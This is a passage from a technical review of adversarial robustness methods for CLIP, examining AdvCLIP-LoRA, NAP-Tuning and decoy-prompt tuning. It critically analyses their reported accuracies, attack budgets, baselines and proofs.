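### LoRA in both encoders

*Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdvCLIP-LoRA, which puts rank-2 LoRA modules in both of CLIP's encoders. If every attention and MLP matrix has a module, as the paper's formulation implies, the image encoder has about 0.33 million trainable weights, a fourteenth as many as the rank-32 LoRA that Yuan and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10.

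The training budget is an epsilon of 10, presumably 10/255, with between one and ten attack steps per update. The table gives results for a ViT-B/16 (patches of 16 × 16 pixels) with ten attack steps, next to LoRA without adversarial training. PGD-20 ran at only 2/255. All figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Images per class | Training | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, PGD-20 | Caltech101, clean | Caltech101, PGD-20 |
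|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary LoRA | 70.24 | 4.73 | 94.20 | 26.26 |
| 1 | AdvCLIP-LoRA | 42.88 | 22.38 | 77.51 | 40.76 |
| 4 | Ordinary LoRA | 71.52 | 5.12 | 95.16 | 29.19 |
| 4 | AdvCLIP-LoRA | 65.93 | 45.07 | 95.03 | 89.36 |
| 16 | Ordinary LoRA | 73.41 | 5.51 | 96.31 | 31.05 |
| 16 | AdvCLIP-LoRA | 67.00 | 57.56 | 96.09 | 91.98 |

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet by 27 points with one image per class and by about six points with 16. Using more attack steps per update improves robustness but reduces clean accuracy. With 16 images per class and one attack step per update, accuracy was 72.03% on clean images and 30.24% under PGD-20.

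These numbers look too good. On ImageNet, the model trained on 16 images per class loses only 9 points to an attack at 2/255. Relative to the attack budget, that is about the same loss as for the ViT-B that Rebuffi and colleagues trained adversarially from scratch on all of ImageNet, although this model was adapted with rank-2 matrices on 16,000 images. The result also depends heavily on patch size. With a ViT-B/32 and the same settings, accuracy under PGD-20 was 17.93%, less than a third of the ViT-B/16 figure, though clean accuracy was only three points lower.

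Ghiasvand and colleagues also tested with FGSM at an epsilon of 10, but those figures are best ignored because the test probably changed between runs. On Food101 with 16 images per class, FGSM accuracy rose from 32.68% to 66.18% when the number of training attack steps increased from four to six, while PGD accuracy rose by only seven points. FGSM accuracy also jumped between these two settings on Caltech101 and DTD, a texture dataset, but not on ImageNet.

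There is a further puzzle in the training formula. It updates one perturbation $\delta$, using the gradient averaged over the batch, and adds it to every image. The inner problem is then

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(x+\delta)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta} L(x+\delta)\Big]$$

where the right-hand side is ordinary adversarial training, with a separate perturbation for each image. Training on the left-hand side prepares a model for one pattern shared by all images, which is a much weaker attacker. As Zheng and colleagues' experiments showed, robustness to such a pattern may not extend to other attacks. The code may well keep one perturbation per image, contrary to the formula. If it doesn't, the high PGD scores are even harder to explain.

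The accompanying convergence proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation, meaning it has a single peak. A deep network's loss generally isn't strongly concave, so the proof doesn't settle any of this.

Every run puts LoRA modules in both encoders, so the results don't show how much adapting the image encoder contributes. Running AutoAttack on the merged model, first with LoRA in the image encoder alone and then in both, would measure that contribution and also test the main reported figures.

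### NAP-Tuning

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NAP-Tuning*, combine deep prompts with small correcting networks, which they call TokenRefiners. In each of the twelve blocks, a refiner first adjusts the incoming tokens, and the block then processes them together with that block's prompts:

$$h_\ell = L_\ell\big([P_\ell,\, R_\ell(h_{\ell-1})]\big), \qquad R_\ell(h) = h + g_\ell(h)$$

Here $L_\ell$ is the frozen block, $P_\ell$ its prompts and $g_\ell$ a two-layer network that processes each token separately. $g_\ell$ is nearly a bottleneck adapter at the entrance of each block. With a hidden width of 96, these networks would have about 1.8 million parameters in the image encoder, and with a width of 768, about 14 million. The text encoder has its own prompts and refiners.

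Zhang and colleagues train the refiners on the clean cross-entropy plus a weighted adversarial one, the same combination that Eskandar and colleagues used for prompts. They describe the refiners as purifying the features of an attacked image, that is, moving them back towards the clean ones, though the loss doesn't compare the two. Only the weight is new, and it rises along an S-shaped curve from 0.03 to almost 5 during training, so the model first learns the task mostly from clean images. Ngnawé and colleagues got a similar effect by raising epsilon.

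Training used 16 images per class and PGD-5 at 1/255. The table gives mean accuracy over 11 datasets for a ViT-B/16, with the tests also at 1/255:

| Trained parts | Clean (%) | PGD-100 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Text prompts | 73.9 | 4.4 | 0.1 |
| Image prompts | 54.4 | 21.0 | 16.4 |
| Separate image and text prompts | 51.1 | 20.5 | 16.6 |
| FAP | 68.5 | 37.8 | 16.1 |
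| NAP-Tuning | 73.5 | 49.9 | 48.9 |

The result in the second row is expected, because text prompts change only the text vectors. Training them amounts to retraining the head on top of fragile features, and Hua and colleagues' head-only models also scored below 1% on a standard ViT-B. Image prompts provide nearly all the robustness that comes from prompts. Adding separate text prompts gained 0.2 points under AutoAttack here and lost 0.5 with a ViT-B/32.

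The refiners matter far more than the prompts. In an ablation under PGD-100, image-side refiners provided most of the improvement, and adding text-side refiners improved results further on every dataset. The attack changes only the images, but text-side refiners can adjust the text vectors to suit the altered image vectors. No one tested the refiners without prompts, so the prompts may contribute very little. Varying the number of prompts from 1 to 16 hardly changed the results.

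The number of blocks with prompts matters more. On most datasets, adding prompts to all twelve blocks worked best. On ImageNet, robust accuracy peaked with prompts in about four blocks. This fits the suggestion in R-Adapt that CLIP's early layers matter most, but Zhang and colleagues attribute it to overfitting on the small training set.

In one ablation, Zhang and colleagues report that training without refiners collapses to near-random accuracy on both ImageNet and Oxford Flowers. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where separate image and text prompts without refiners reached 17.0% on ImageNet under AutoAttack. A poor learning rate could be part of the problem, since they list a single starting rate of 0.0001 and prompts usually need a much higher rate than other modules.

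NAP-Tuning's lead over FAP also depends on the attack. It is 12 points under PGD-100 and 33 points under AutoAttack. FAP's accuracy drops 22 points from the first attack to the second, including a fall from 75.3% to 19.4% on Oxford Flowers, while NAP-Tuning's drops only one point. FAP's large drop suggests that PGD-100 overestimated its robustness because its gradients were misleading.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how far an attack moves the image features. The mean distance was 8.67 in the original CLIP, 8.63 with text prompts, 4.87 with image prompts and 1.96 with NAP-Tuning. This ranking is consistent with the accuracies, but CLIP compares only the directions of feature vectors. A module that shortened all the vectors would reduce the distance without making the model more robust, so the angle between the clean and attacked features would have been a better measure.

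### Why 1/255 is an easy test

Most of the results in the earlier sections are for a budget eight times as large. Zhang and colleagues trained NAP-Tuning with three budgets and tested each model with four. The clean accuracy of the first model identifies the dataset as Oxford Flowers. All figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Training epsilon | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
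| 1/255 | 96.1 | 86.5 | 67.0 | 17.1 | 0.1 |
| 2/255 | 94.2 | 87.2 | 75.3 | 38.1 | 1.3 |
| 4/255 | 87.5 | 79.2 | 75.7 | 55.9 | 11.8 |

The model that produced the main results has no robustness at 8/255. Training at 4/255 raises robust accuracy at 8/255 to 11.8% but lowers clean accuracy by almost nine points. Zhao and Bagchi's adapters kept 46.82% accuracy on Oxford Flowers at 8/255, though they were trained at that budget and inside a ViT-B that was already robust.

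The table is also good evidence that the attack works. Accuracy falls steadily towards zero as the budget grows, which would be unlikely if the attack had left out the refiners.

A budget of 4/255 is harder to defend against than 1/255 but is still half the usual budget for CIFAR-10. Comparing the CLIP results here with the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 can't show that one kind of module is better than another.

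### Against full fine-tuning of CLIP

Zhang and colleagues compared NAP-Tuning with TeCoA applied to the whole image encoder of a ViT-B/32. NAP-Tuning averaged 69.1% accuracy on clean images and 44.9% under PGD-100, while TeCoA averaged 36.8% on clean images and 21.5% under attack. They conclude that changing the encoder's weights destroys what CLIP learned in pretraining.

The TeCoA baseline looks weak, however. *Learning What Not to Learn* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested the kind of encoder TeCoA published, also a ViT-B/32, on the same 11 datasets without further tuning. At 1/255 it scored about 55% on clean images and 40% to 42% under PGD-100. Two groups of classes were tested separately, which makes the task easier, but that probably doesn't explain the whole 18-point difference in clean accuracy.

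The training data may explain the rest. Zhang and colleagues list the time for a TeCoA run on Oxford Pets, which suggests that they fine-tuned the encoder on each small dataset. With 16 images for each of 37 breeds, they would have tuned about 86 million weights on 592 images. Fine-tuning on a large dataset first is a different method and would probably work much better. The comparison therefore supports small modules when there are very few images, but it doesn't show that they beat full adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP in general.

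The saving in compute is modest too. On Oxford Pets, NAP-Tuning took 99 minutes and TeCoA took 123. Text prompts took 34 minutes because their gradients don't have to pass through the image encoder.

### Overfitting to the seen classes

All the CLIP results so far, except those for the untuned TeCoA encoder, come from classes that the modules were trained on. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported that adversarial prompt tuning makes CLIP progressively worse on classes left out of training. They split each dataset's classes into a seen and an unseen group, trained on 16 images for each seen class, and tracked the loss on test images from both groups. On Caltech101 at 4/255, the loss under attack and the gap between it and the clean loss both stayed level for seen classes but kept growing for unseen ones. The growing gap means that the model was losing robustness in particular on the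 unseen classes.

This differs from ordinary robust overfitting, in which a model does worse on new images of the same classes. It appeared at every learning rate tested between 0.001 and 0.004, and in runs of 50 to 200 epochs.

They attribute it to shortcuts, meaning features that separate the attacked images of the seen classes but say nothing about other classes. Their remedy adds decoy prompts, whose job is to learn the shortcuts so that the prompt in actual use can avoid them. (They call the method ADAPT, but it has no connection with Eskandar and colleagues' ADAPT.) Each training step updates one decoy and the target prompt with separate losses:

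$$L_{\text{decoy}} = C_d(x') + \alpha\cos(t_d, t_H)$$

$$L_{\text{target}} = C_t(x') + \beta\,\|t_t - t_H\|_1 + \lambda\cos^2(\bar t_t, \bar t_d)$$

$C_d$ and $C_t$ are the cross-entropies with the decoy's text vectors $t_d$ and the target's $t_t$, and $t_H$ are the vectors of hand-written descriptions. A bar marks an average over classes. Training moves the decoy away from the ordinary meaning of the class names while fitting it to classify attacked images, and it keeps the target close to that meaning and orthogonal to the decoy. The user discards the decoys after training, so they don't add to the running time.

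The basic version trains only text prompts, and a second version adds deep image prompts linked to the text prompts, as in FAP. All of them use a ViT-B/32 with TeCoA's robust weights. The table gives averages over 11 datasets at 4/255, with clean accuracy first and accuracy under PGD-100 second, in per cent:

| Trained parts | Seen classes | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|
| None (TeCoA) | 44.51 / 14.62 | 42.16 / 16.14 |
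| Text prompts | 58.62 / 27.40 | 30.13 / 10.96 |
| Text prompts with decoys | 60.04 / 27.48 | 38.98 / 15.65 |
| Image and text prompts (FAP) | 58.00 / 27.96 | 39.77 / 16.17 |
| Image and text prompts with decoys | 56.82 / 28.52 | 41.39 / 17.76 |

Text prompts without decoys nearly double robust accuracy on seen classes but reduce it by a third on unseen classes. Adding decoys prevents most of that loss.

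The decoys account for only part of the gain over plain text prompts. They influence the target through the last term of its loss, so removing that term shows how much they contribute. Without it, robust accuracy on unseen classes was 13.16%, so roughly half of the 4.7-point gain comes from staying close to the hand-written descriptions. This accounts for a larger share of the gain in clean accuracy, 7.4 of 8.9 points.

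Image prompts add little on seen classes here, between 0.6 and 1.0 points of robustness. In NAP-Tuning's experiments they were the only prompts that helped. The difference is the backbone. TeCoA's encoder already resists attacks, so moving the text vectors is enough to use what it has, much as linear probing did well on a robust ViT. (One result doesn't fit. Chen and colleagues also report 35.40% at 4/255 for text prompts on OpenCLIP, a reproduction of CLIP with ordinary pretraining. Either someone had adversarially fine-tuned that encoder first, or the attack failed.)

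On unseen classes, FAP seems to avoid the overfitting without decoys. The image prompts may be the reason, but FAP trained for only 10 epochs, while the text prompts trained for up to 200, so it also had less time to overfit. Stopping the text prompts' training after 10 epochs would show which explanation is right.

The gains on unseen classes are smaller under AutoAttack. Over ten of the datasets, the untuned TeCoA encoder scored 13.18%, FAP 12.19%, and image and text prompts with decoys 13.79%, only 0.6 points better than no tuning. The decoy method also does poorly on some datasets. On EuroSAT, which contains satellite images, its accuracy under PGD-100 on unseen classes was 20.05%, compared with 28.00% for FAP. It did better with FARE's robust weights, raising the average from 20.95% to 25.74%.

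Chen and colleagues also tried an attack that uses the decoys to pick the three most confusable wrong classes and then targets each in turn. It lowered the text version's accuracy from 15.65% to 13.66% on unseen classes and from 27.48% to 23.62% on seen ones. Since AutoAttack also targets wrong classes, the extra drop may be due more to the targeting than to the decoys.

Their proof that robustness carries over to new classes splits each image vector into a meaningful part and a shortcut part, and shows that changes in the shortcut part can't alter the prediction if the target prompt largely ignores it. But the proof assumes that the meaningful part still identifies the class by a safe margin when the image is under attack, which is most of what one would want to prove.

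Another way to avoid overfitting to a task's classes is not to train on them. *TAME* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from prompts trained on ImageNet and adjusts them separately for each test image, without labels. The adjustment favours confident, consistent predictions across several altered copies of the image, and brings the statistics of the image's tokens closer to reference values from ImageNet. In the paper's threat model, the attacker computes the perturbation before this adjustment begins. An attacker who also computed gradients through the adjustment would be a harder test.
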